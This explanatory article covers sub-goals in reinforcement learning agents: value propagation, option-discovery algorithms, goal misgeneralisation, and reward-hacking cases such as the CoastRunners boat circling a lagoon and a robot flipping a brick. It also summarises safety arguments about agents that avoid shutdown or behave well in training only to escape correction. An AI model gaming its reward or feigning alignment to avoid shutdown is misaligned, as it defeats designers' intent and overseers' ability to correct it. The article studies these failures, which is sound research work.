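# Sub-goals and Unexpected Strategies in Simple Reinforcement Learning Agents

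## What counts as a sub-goal in a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, without being shown the right moves. The agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and a learning rule adjusts the agent so that actions that tended to precede high rewards become more likely. Such agents have learned to play video games, chess and Go, and to control robots.

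Designers usually reward a reinforcement learning agent only for an outcome, such as winning a game, leaving a maze or opening a chest. While learning to reach that outcome, agents often come to seek other things along the way that nobody specified. People usually call these sub-goals, but they use the word loosely. For example, one agent always walks through a certain doorway because the exit lies behind it, while another keeps heading for the doorway even after someone moves the exit. People might say that either agent has the doorway as a sub-goal, but the two cases support very different conclusions about how the agent will behave in a new environment.

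### The basic vocabulary

At every moment the environment is in some state. In a maze, the state is the agent's position and anything else that affects what happens next, such as whether the agent is carrying a key. The agent observes the state, or part of it, and takes an action, such as one step to the left. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, a single number that is often zero. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's weights. An episode is one run from start to finish.

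Agents normally maximise the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the rewards on the coming steps, the discounted total is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A reward on the next step counts in full, and a reward on the eighth step is multiplied by γ⁷. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from then on if it keeps following its policy, and a value function estimates that total for each state. A state that gives no reward can still have a high value because reward tends to follow it.

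Three learning algorithms recur in this field. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the value of each available action in each state, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a policy (the actor) using a value estimate (the critic), and limits how much each update can change the policy. A2C (advantage actor-critic) also trains an actor with a critic, and makes actions more likely if they turn out better than the critic's estimate.

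### A key, a chest and where value comes from

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of nine squares, numbered 0 to 8. It starts on square 0, with a key on square 3 and a locked chest on square 8. The agent picks up the key by stepping onto it. If the agent steps onto the chest while carrying the key, the chest opens, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. All other rewards are 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

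The direct route takes eight steps, so the start is worth 0.9⁷, about 0.48. Just after taking the key the agent is five steps from the reward, and that state is worth 0.9⁴, about 0.66. The key itself has paid nothing. Here are the values of all the squares under the best policy, for an agent with the key and for one without it (an experimenter could set the agent down beyond the key, empty-handed):

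| Square | 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 (key) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the key | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | – | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| With the key | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Without the key, value rises towards square 3 from both sides. An agent beside the chest does best to walk away from it, even though the chest is the only source of reward in the corridor. A corridor with no chest, where picking up the key gave a reward of 0.59 and ended the episode, would produce exactly the same upper row. The values before the agent has the key therefore don't show whether the key is itself rewarding or only useful for getting a reward later.

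Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, note that reinforcement learning models often treat highly rewarding states as end goals and states of high value as sub-goals. This is a serviceable rule of thumb, but here it picks out the wrong square, because the most valuable state is the one beside the chest with the key in hand. Value also rises by the same factor at every step along the direct route, including at the key. The key stands out because it changes the value of other squares, such as square 7, which is worth 1.00 with the key and 0.43 without it.

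A new agent has none of these numbers. Suppose that all its estimates start at zero and that after some wandering it happens to open the chest. A standard rule, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate V(s) of each state the agent leaves, using the reward R it has just received and the estimate V(s′) of the state it has entered:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α sets how much of the error each update corrects. Suppose α is 1, so that each update corrects the whole error, and the agent takes the direct route in every episode. In the first episode, only the last step changes a value, setting square 7 to 1. In the second, the step from square 6 leads to a state already worth 1, so square 6 becomes 0.9. Square 5 becomes 0.81 in the third episode, and square 4 becomes 0.73 in the fourth. In the fifth, the value of the state in which the agent has just taken the key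 becomes 0.66.

From then on, taking the key affects the estimates as a reward would. The step from square 2 onto the key brings no reward, but the rule now gives square 2 an estimate of 0.9 × 0.66, or 0.59, and two episodes later the estimate for the start is 0.48. In an actor-critic agent, the same rise in estimated value strengthens whatever action led to the key. Practical algorithms use smaller step sizes and often carry credit back several steps at a time, which changes the speed of the process but not its direction.

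This arithmetic on stored estimates explains why an agent would learn to fetch the key, but it doesn't settle whether anything in the agent should be called a goal.

### Four senses of the word

If an observer watches the trained agent walk to square 3 and on to square 8, and reports that the key is its sub-goal, the weakest reading is that the key is a waypoint, a state through which the agent reliably passes. Recording enough episodes will establish that, but the results need to be compared with a baseline, such as an agent moving at random. In a single corridor, even a random walker must cross square 3 to reach the chest, so the crossing is better evidence of the corridor's layout than of anything particular to the agent. The same problem arises with doorways and other bottleneck states, which most routes between two regions must pass through. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and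 colleagues, 2022) includes a suitable baseline for agents in a gridworld, a small world of squares, where they earned reward for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained with long episodes picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random, so there was no sign that they sought the shields they still passed over.

A sub-goal can also be a target that a programmer or a second algorithm assigns to the agent, such as reaching square 3 first. The program may give a bonus reward for reaching the target, or train an option, which is a reusable stretch of behaviour that stops there. Reading the code, or logging the targets as the program issues them, shows which sub-goals of this kind the agent received, but not what it learned. The agent may fail to pursue its assigned target, or may reach it and never go on to the chest.

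A much stronger claim is that the key is an encoded target, meaning that some pattern of activity in the network represents the key or its location and steers the agent's actions. Behaviour cannot show whether this is true. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent in a gridworld may miss its goal while acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of the grid. The study therefore decoded a map of the grid from the internal activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, and judged the model's moves against both that map and the real grid.

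Decoding of this sort commonly uses a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the policy uses it, since a network can carry information that never affects its output. To test whether the policy uses it, the experimenter needs to overwrite the activations so that they encode a different square and see whether the agent walks there instead. Even if it does, there is some doubt about what to call the pattern. Amir and colleagues observe that a subject may not represent a task as the experimenter does, and what the experimenter labels "key" might be "yellow object" or "nearest thing I can pick up" to the agent.

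Finally, the key may be a persistent target, something the agent seeks even when it no longer leads to reward. One can test this by making the key useless, for instance by unlocking the chest, and seeing whether the agent still seeks it. The test works only if an agent that seeks keys for themselves would behave differently from one that seeks them to open chests, and many changes to the environment don't meet this condition. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) illustrates this with mazes that contain several keys and chests, where only chests give reward. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that valued keys for themselves would act much like one that valued only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it would make long detours for keys it could never use. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) report roughly this behaviour from their trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization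 in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Psychologists have long used a similar test on animals, but they interpret persistence in nearly the opposite way. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that control behaviour rationally and combine with new knowledge about the world. It cites the devaluation test, in which an outcome that used to be rewarding stops being so, for example because the experimenter has moved the water in a maze. A rat that promptly stops visiting the old location shows evidence of a goal, while one that keeps going there shows a habit.

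In a classic experiment, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets nauseating while the lever was out of reach. When the lever was returned but no longer delivered pellets, these rats pressed it less than untreated rats from the start, even though pressing had never made them ill. Adams later found that the nausea treatment had little effect on lever pressing in rats that had been trained with 500 rewarded presses instead of 100.

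An agent that still walks to square 3 after somebody has unlocked the chest may be seeking the key or just have a habit of walking there. Moving the key shows which. An agent acting from habit will go to the old square, while a key-seeking agent will go to the new one, even if it has to take a route it has never used. Another test is whether the agent can combine goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat with one route to a large cheese by way of a small blue one, and another by way of a small pink one. Averaging the two routes could send the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. A rat that combined the goals would plan a path that collected all three.

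Standard DQN, PPO and A2C agents don't learn an explicit model of the environment that they could use to work out the consequences of a change. They revise their estimates through further experience, but experimenters usually freeze the weights before testing. It is therefore unsurprising if an agent keeps some of its old behavior after a change, unless it can observe the change and its training covered something similar.

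The four senses of "sub-goal" can't be ranked so that meeting one implies meeting all those below it. A planner that encodes the key well would drop it as a target once the chest was open. A crude reflex such as "step towards anything yellow" would keep moving the agent towards the key after that, even if the key were moved to a new square, without encoding any plan to fetch it.

### A wrong reward and a wrong goal

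An agent can competently do something undesirable for two different reasons. Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, occurs when the reward is wrong and the agent earns a lot of it in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent is given the right reward but learns to pursue something else that coincided with it in training.

The corridor can produce both. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for every pick-up of the key, hoping to speed up learning, and the agent can drop the key in one step and pick it up again in the next. Just after the first pick-up, going on to the chest is worth 0.66, while dropping and retrieving the key forever is worth 0.9 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.95. The best policy therefore never opens the chest. This is reward hacking, and more training would only make the agent better at it. With a bonus of 0.1,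 the loop is worth only 0.47, and the agent behaves as the designer hoped.

If the bonus is removed, so that only opening chests earns a reward, and the agent is trained in mazes where keys are scarce and every key opens a chest, gathering keys as fast as possible works well. In a maze full of spare keys, the agent may go on gathering them while chests remain unopened. The reward never favoured this behaviour, but it didn't rule it out either.

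Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation by the agent's score. A reward-hacking agent scores highly on the reward function, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on it in the new environment. Shah and colleagues describe the same contrast using three objectives: what the designers intend, what they write down, and what best describes the resulting behaviour. Specification gaming is a gap between the first two, and goal misgeneralisation is a gap between the written objective and the behaviour.

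A low score alone is weak evidence of goal misgeneralisation, because an agent that bumps into walls also scores poorly. The agent must also stay competent. Langosco and colleagues formalise this by comparing two probabilities of the agent's path τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is averaged over agents that pursue various possible rewards. The second, p_dev(τ), is averaged over fixed rules of behaviour with no particular goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward in the new environment is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ).

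On a small grid they could calculate both. They expressed each as a negative logarithm, so a lower number means a more likely path. A policy that walked efficiently to the goal's old location scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a fixed rule. A policy that had memorised its moves, and got stuck when it started somewhere new, scored 72 and 69. The method separates the cases well, but the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and the method depends on a prior list of goals the agent might have.

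Shah and colleagues give a looser definition that covers any learning system. The system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour there must fit some other goal. They state that the system need not represent a goal internally or desire to pursue one. Goal misgeneralisation is thus a claim about persistent targets, and showing that a target is encoded requires separate evidence from inside the network.

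The two failures are hard to tell apart when nobody knows exactly what training rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model tuned on human ratings, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative when it should have learned to be harmless. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first, and they may have preferred such answers, in which case the model learned what it was rewarded for.

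The right reward also does not always exist. Abel and Ho restate a 2021 theorem that in every standard finite environment, there is some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward depending only on the latest step can reproduce. This problem rarely arises in mazes. If the aim is an open chest, a reward for an open chest captures it.

Agents in corridors need this much care because writers on AI safety cite them as evidence about far more capable systems. They argue that such systems will also form their own goals in training, and that most goals give a capable system some reason to avoid being switched off. Langosco and colleagues conclude that training a system on a reward does not guarantee that it will pursue that reward. Shah and colleagues go further and imagine a system that behaves well in training only because it knows that its operators would otherwise shut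 it down. During training, it would behave exactly like a system with the intended goal. They call their most detailed story of catastrophe "quite implausible" as written, though they know of no technical reason that rules it out.

How much a small agent can add to this argument depends on its kind of sub-goal. A waypoint in one maze predicts little about the next maze, whereas a persistent target already involves a change of circumstances. Even for persistent targets, the evidence shows that the failure can happen but gives little idea of how often, because Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce it, as they acknowledge.

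## Algorithms designed to find sub-goals

Most research on sub-goals concerns targets that an algorithm assigns to an agent. An agent that receives reward only at the end of a long task may wander for many steps before it receives any. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tried to reduce this delay with algorithms that choose useful intermediate states and train the agent to reach them. The open questions are which states to choose and how much they help.

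### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced the field's standard building block, the option, in 1999. An option is a triple (I, π, β). The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The agent follows the policy π while the option runs, and the termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops in each state. In the corridor with the key and the chest, an option for fetching the key could start on any square when the agent has no key, move the agent towards square 3, and stop once the agent has the key.

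The agent chooses between options and single actions on the same terms, by comparing estimated values. If option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and stops in state s′, the agent corrects its estimate as follows:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, o)]

Here max Q(s′, ·) is the highest estimate among all the actions and options available in s′. In the corridor, once the state with the key in hand has a value of 0.66, running the key-fetching option once from square 0 gives that option a value of 0.9³ × 0.66, or 0.48, at square 0. One-step updates took three episodes to carry the same value back to the start.

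### Finding a doorway

The usual test is a grid of two rooms joined by a doorway. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through the Discovery of Useful Subgoals* (McGovern and Barto, 2001) used a grid of 21 by 10 squares. The agent started somewhere in the left room and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a corner of the right room. Each move went in the chosen direction nine times out of ten. The agent learned by Q-learning, the method DQN is based on, and stored its estimates in a table.

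The agent first collects paths. Simply counting visits to each square doesn't reveal the doorway, because the agent spends most of its time milling about inside the rooms. Counting each square at most once per path works better, but the counts are noisy and make no use of failed attempts. McGovern and Barto therefore scored each square by its diverse density, which is high if the square lies on or near every successful path and far from every unsuccessful one. The score of a square c is a product over all the paths. A successful path contributes the factor

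1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

where pⱼ is close to 1 if the path's jth square is close to c and falls towards 0 with distance. An unsuccessful path contributes (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)… instead. If ten successful paths all pass through the doorway, each contributes a factor near 1. A square in the middle of a room that three of those paths missed by a wide margin gets three factors near 0, which ruin its score.

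The goal square would rank first because every successful path ends there, so the programmers excluded the squares around the start and the goal by hand. A square also had to peak repeatedly to become a sub-goal. Each time it peaked, its running score c̄ became λ(c̄ + 1), with λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9, a square that peaks in every episode scores 0.9, then 1.71, then 2.44, and approaches 9. A square became a sub-goal when its score passed a threshold.

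The algorithm then builds an option for reaching that square. Its initiation set consists of the states that the agent visited shortly before the doorway on its saved paths. To train the option's policy, the algorithm replays the saved experience with a reward of −1 for every step and 0 for arriving. These rewards affect only the option's own value estimates, and the main task still gives a reward only at the goal.

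The agents got their options around episode 20. Averaged over 30 runs, they then learned markedly faster than agents with only single actions. But when McGovern and Barto replayed the same experience to update the agent's main value estimates, without creating an option, learning sped up almost as much. So most of the benefit on the original task came from extra practice at reaching the doorway.

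When the goal moved to a different corner and moves became less reliable, agents that kept their doorway options learned the new task much faster than agents starting from scratch. Agents that kept their old value estimates instead did much worse than those starting from scratch, because the estimates led them towards the old goal. The doorway options were still useful because they stored the route to the doorway separately from the goal.

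McGovern and Barto also tested their algorithm on a simulated robot that had to find a ball and put it down near a wall. Over 30 runs, the algorithm identified being close to the ball and facing it as a sub-goal. This is sensible, but they had restricted the search to the ball's width and position in the robot's camera view, so there was little else to find. A more basic limitation is that the agent must complete the whole task by ordinary means before the search has any successful paths to work with.

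### Other ways to choose a sub-goal

An algorithm can find a doorway sooner by analysing the whole map of the environment. *Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) turns the agent's history into a graph, with a node for every state visited and an arrow for every move observed. The capacity of an arrow from i to j is the share of visits to i that led to j. A standard algorithm then finds the minimum cut, the set of arrows with the smallest total capacity whose removal separates a chosen starting state from the goal. A doorway is a natural place to cut even if the agent has rarely been through it.

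A cut that isolates one corner square would be useless, so they accepted a cut only if it scored highly on

(states on one side × states on the other) / number of arrows cut

In a grid of 100 squares divided in half by a wall with one gap, each pair of adjoining squares counts as one connection. A cut at the gap scores 50 × 50 / 1, or 2,500, while cutting off a corner scores 1 × 99 / 2, or about 50. Over 50 runs on a two-room grid, the options noticeably improved learning within 2 to 3 episodes, whereas the diverse density method had needed about 25 on the same maze.

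Both methods depend on the goal, and neither would find a doorway that leads away from it. Özgür Şimşek and Andrew Barto wanted sub-goals that would serve many tasks. In 2004 they proposed looking for states that lead from familiar ground into unfamiliar ground, as a doorway does when the agent first goes through it. Later Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, gave a more general definition. The betweenness of a state v is

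Σ (σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ) wₛₜ

where the sum runs over all pairs of other states s and t, σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and wₛₜ is a weight for how much the pair matters. A state is a sub-goal if its betweenness is higher than that of its neighbours.

In the corridor with the key and chest, the only state that meets this condition under equal weights is standing on square 3 with the key just taken. The shortest paths between 91 ordered pairs of other states pass through it, and the next highest count is 60. The state beside the chest with the key in hand has the highest value in the corridor, but its count is only 15. Betweenness therefore identifies the state where the agent has just taken the key, which a search for high-value states would miss.

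Şimşek and Barto tested the idea in two gridworlds, a taxi simulation, a playroom with a light switch and a toy monkey, and noughts and crosses. The sub-goals matched common sense. In the taxi world they included picking up the passenger and reaching the destination, and in noughts and crosses they were positions from which the agent could threaten two lines at once. In the gridworlds and the playroom, each agent faced 100 tasks with randomly chosen goals. Agents with these sub-goals learned much faster than agents with only single actions. Randomly chosen sub-goals sometimes helped, but far less, so simply having options did not explain the whole gain. The comparison leaves out the effort of discovery, because the agents received options that already followed the best route to each sub-goal.

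Skill chaining, which Konidaris and Barto introduced in 2009, needs no map and works where positions and speeds vary continuously. The agent first learns an option that reaches the goal from nearby, along with the set of states from which this option works. Reaching any state in that set becomes the sub-goal of the next option, and the process repeats back towards the start. The sub-goals therefore need not be doorways or other landmarks. In the corridor, an agent that could reliably open the chest from squares 5 to 7 with the key in hand would next learn to reach one of those squares with the key. Konidaris and Barto tested the method on a simulated game in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles into a hole, and found that it outperformed learning without options.

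Mesbah, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) still test on two rooms in *Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations*. Their agent chooses at each step between a fine map and a coarse one that merges 3-by-3 blocks of squares. The coarse map speeds up learning in open space but fails around a doorway, where the merged squares require different moves. The squares where the agent keeps switching between maps therefore mark the bottleneck. Their agent identified the doorway by episode 40, and they report that the method works even when up to half of the movement is random, where a graph built from observed moves can mislead.

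All these rules for choosing sub-goals rest on intuition. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) studied the best choice for an agent that already has a model of the environment and computes values by repeated sweeps over all the states. They looked for the smallest set of options that lets this computation finish within a given number of sweeps, and proved that finding it is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. An option that jumps from some state to the goal speeds up the computation for states near its starting point, so the problem includes the classic one of covering an area with as few patches as possible. Even their approximate algorithms take more computation than solving the original maze. In practice, finding options saves computation only if they are useful on many tasks.

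### When options do harm

Options can slow learning even if finding them takes no extra experience or computation. Suppose the reward is in a corner ten steps from the doorway, and an untrained agent chooses at random among four single moves and an option that takes it to the doorway. The option would be excellent for changing rooms, but here it gives each choice a one in five chance of sending the agent back to the doorway, away from the reward. The agent makes ten single moves in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and most of those sequences don't lead to the corner.

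*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), cites a 2008 study by Jong and colleagues for this danger of bad exploration. It also notes that single actions can always express the best policy. Adding options therefore cannot raise the best attainable score, and an agent restricted to a fixed set of options may be unable to reach it.

In 2017, Bacon, Harb and Precup let training decide what the options should be, using an algorithm called the option-critic. The programmer fixes the number of options, and the algorithm adjusts their policies and termination conditions together, in small steps toward higher reward on the task. It has no list of sub-goals and gives no bonus for reaching one. In a grid of four rooms, the options nevertheless tended to stop near the doorways, and when the experimenters moved the goal, the agents recovered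 faster than agents without options.

However, these options often degenerate. They tend to shrink until each lasts a single step, or one option may take over the whole task. The rule for stopping helps explain the shrinking. Training makes an option more likely to stop in a state if continuing is worth less than choosing afresh. But an agent that chooses afresh can choose the same option again, so if it picks the best option available, continuing can never be worth more. Training therefore pushes options only towards stopping. Harb, Bacon, Klissarov and Precup proposed in 2018 to give the agent a small penalty for each switch, which keeps options longer but leaves the programmer to decide how long they should be. Mesbah and colleagues add that methods of this family are slow to find options.

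### Paying for something other than the goal

A designer can also encourage a sub-goal without options, by changing the reward. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg showed in 2010, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, that this can be the best thing to do even for a designer who cares only about the original reward. They kept apart the designer's measure of success, F, and the reward r on which the agent learns. The best r is the one whose agent ends its life with the highest expected F:

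r* = argmax over r of E[F(history of an agent that learns from r)]

An agent with unlimited time and ability could do no better than to learn from F itself, but an agent with a short life can score higher on F by learning from a different r.

The corridor shows why. An agent that steps left or right at random, and stays put when it hits the end wall, takes 12 steps on average to reach the key but 72 to open the chest. An agent rewarded only for opening the chest may spend much of a short life learning nothing, while one also rewarded for reaching the key starts learning about six times sooner. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues searched over many reward functions for an agent that found food in boxes, where only eating counted towards F. The best reward functions also rewarded the agent for opening a box. This was true even when the boxes contained no food for the first half of the agent's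 life, because an agent that had learned to open them could get the food once it appeared.

A denser reward can create loops like the one the corridor's key bonus caused. Potential-based shaping avoids these loops by designing bonuses in a way that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. A reward chosen by Singh and colleagues' method has no such guarantee, because it is tuned to a particular kind of agent, lifetime and range of environments. An agent with more time, or in a world of empty boxes, might keep opening boxes for no benefit. That would be reward hacking, not goal misgeneralisation, because the designer had rewarded it for opening boxes.

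### Sub-goals in networks that predict actions

In all the work so far, researchers wrote a rule for finding sub-goals, a set of empty options to fill, or an extra reward. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google, examines networks that had none of these. The researchers trained the networks to predict what goal-seeking agents would do next, then looked for sub-goals inside them.

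One of the two test worlds is a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls whose positions change every episode. Each task is to visit certain colours in a given order. Stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode, and only completing the whole sequence earns the reward of 1. The colours come in four fixed pairs, and each pair counts as one sub-goal. In the other world, a simulated four-legged robot with eight controllable joints has a similar task with four colours.

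For the grid, they generated paths that followed the shortest routes through 16 tasks, each with three pairs. They trained a six-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next action, with little or no weight on predicting the next observation. The data contained no rewards and no labels showing which colour an agent was heading for. Linear probes on the middle layers still identified the current pair about 50% of the time, compared with 30% in the earlier layers and about 25% for guessing among four pairs. This accuracy is modest, but perfect accuracy was impossible because the first few steps towards one colour often look the same as steps towards another. The probe assigned a higher probability to the right pair as the agent went along.

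To find out whether the network uses this information, Kobayashi and colleagues froze it and trained one small controller for each sub-goal. If e is the vector of activations at some layer, the controller replaces it with e + Ue, where U is a matrix that stays the same for as long as the controller is on. Switching on the controller for a pair made the network steer towards that pair. They tested this on a tour of six pairs, twice as long as any in training. None of the five transitions from one pair to the next had occurred in the training data. Switching on the right controllers in the right order solved such tours at a high rate. The controllers learned from labelled examples, so they could have added something of their own. But a fixed linear adjustment is unlikely to contain a whole routine for getting around randomly placed walls, so most of that skill must already have been in the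 network.

They then removed the labels. A second network, the metacontroller, learned to produce controllers by itself while trying to improve the frozen network's predictions. At each step it blends a newly proposed code for a controller, z̃, with the previous code:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

If the switch βₜ is near 0, the old controller stays on, and if it is near 1, a new one takes over. During this stage, the metacontroller could see the entire path, including the part still to come. Nothing in the training objective directly rewarded infrequent switching, but the switch learned to stay near 0 and jump to 1 almost exactly when the agent moved on to its next sub-goal. This structure disappeared when both networks were trained together instead of freezing the first. For most settings, the jointly trained system switched only once, at the beginning, much like an option that takes over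 the whole task.

The codes also worked, though unreliably, outside the situations they came from. When the researchers imposed a code for one colour at step 30, sometimes while the robot was heading elsewhere, the robot reached that colour in 36% of trials, compared with 23% without the intervention. For a move between two colours that never followed each other in training, the success rate rose from 10% to 24%.

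Finally, they used reinforcement learning on the long tours, with a single reward for completing the whole sequence. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the network by trying out individual actions, made no progress because the pretrained network completed a tour only about once in a million attempts. In their method, internal reinforcement learning, the agent chooses codes for controllers, and each code stays active until the switch triggers a new choice. Six choices among four sub-goals allow only 4,096 sequences, so if every controller worked perfectly, choosing at random would occasionally succeed. Across 30 runs in each world, internal reinforcement learning typically reached a high success rate, while none of the alternatives succeeded within a million episodes.

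One failed version helps to explain the result. It had to choose a new code at every step, and although it also began with a relatively high success rate, it did not improve. To improve, the agent therefore had to find the reward occasionally and also make few enough choices that it could learn from the reward which ones had been good. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution about the size of the advantage because they built the tasks out of sub-goals.

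The sub-goals also came from the demonstrations. The paths showed agents heading for one pair of colours after another, and a network predicts such paths better if it keeps track of where the agent is heading. The experiment shows that a network can learn sub-goals from unlabelled behaviour and that other programs can then use them, but not that an agent rewarded only for the final outcome would form them. The option-critic comes closer, since its options learned to stop near doorways without being told to, but the programmer had still supplied a set of options and a mechanism for ending them. Sub-goals speed up learning, which gives some reason to expect ordinary agents to develop them, but a DQN or PPO agent has no separate place to store one and may learn the whole route to the goal as a single habit.

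## Unexpected strategies in agents trained alone

Most agents receive only a reward, with no options or assigned targets, but they can still learn strategies that surprise the people who trained them. Agents that compete also produce surprises, such as the hide-and-seek players that learned to ride on boxes, but the cases below come from agents that trained alone. In most of them, somebody watched the trained agent play and described what it seemed to be doing, and only a few researchers tested the description.

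### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around it, and the researchers used the score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

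A simplified version of the game shows why more training would not have helped. Suppose a target is worth 1, crossing the finishing line earns a single prize of 10 and ends the race, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A boat that hits a target on every fifth step for ever collects

γ⁴ + γ⁹ + γ¹⁴ + … = γ⁴ / (1 − γ⁵) ≈ 19.6

The prize is worth 10 to a boat one step from the line, but only 3.7 to a boat 100 steps away. The best policy is therefore to circle. Circling would still be best if the boat could hit a target only every nine steps, because that loop is worth 10.7. Making the agent more patient makes the problem worse, because at a discount factor of 0.999 the original loop is worth about 200. Ignoring any targets on the way, the prize would have to exceed 53 for a boat 100 steps from the line to do better by finishing.

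This is reward hacking. Each lap earns points directly, so circling is mostly not an instrumental strategy. The only instrumental parts are driving to the lagoon and waiting for the targets to reappear, which earn no points themselves but lead to points.

### Bonuses that an agent cannot farm

Researchers had seen similar loops in the 1990s, when they added bonuses to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

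Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known "bugs" of this sort to the form of the bonus and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the usual reward plus a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

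If the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the discounted total of its bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the agent goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer gives the final state a potential of 0, so the term is zero there too. Either way, the bonuses total −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. They therefore add the same amount to every policy's return and don't change which policy is best.

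The same method fixes the corridor task with the key and the chest, where a bonus of 0.2 for each pick-up rewarded the agent for dropping and retrieving the key forever. Suppose the designer instead gives a potential of 0.2 to every state in which the agent holds the key, and 0 to all others. With γ at 0.9, the agent gains 0.18 when it picks up the key and loses 0.2 when it drops it. The drop comes a step later, so the discounted loss is also 0.18 and the loop gains the agent nothing. An agent that carries the key to the chest loses 0.02 on each step and 0.2 when the chest opens, which again adds up to a discounted loss of 0.18. The agent still gets an immediate signal when it first steps onto square 3.

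Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a result similar to the main theorem in 1975.

Wiewiora (2011) showed that an agent that receives these bonuses makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives no bonuses but starts with value estimates based on the potentials. The potentials therefore act as first guesses that give the agent a head start, and experience can correct them if they are wrong. Even so, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee.

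OpenAI trained the CoastRunners boat on the game's own score, with no separate reward for finishing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. If it had been, the boat would have lost its bonus for a target when the target reappeared, and the loop would have earned nothing overall. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for an underlying reward, however, so it could have helped only if somebody had first written a reward for finishing the race.

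### A flipped brick and a leap off a pyramid

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a red Lego brick and stack it on a blue one, with 7.5 seconds for each attempt. Krakovna and colleagues describe one version of the reward, which increased with the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent turned the brick over, which raised that face. This is reward hacking, but the flip was not a sub-goal, because it earned the reward directly. A better reward would also have required the top face to be above the bottom one and the red brick to line up with the blue. Popov and colleagues later trained agents that stacked the bricks reliably, which was their main result.

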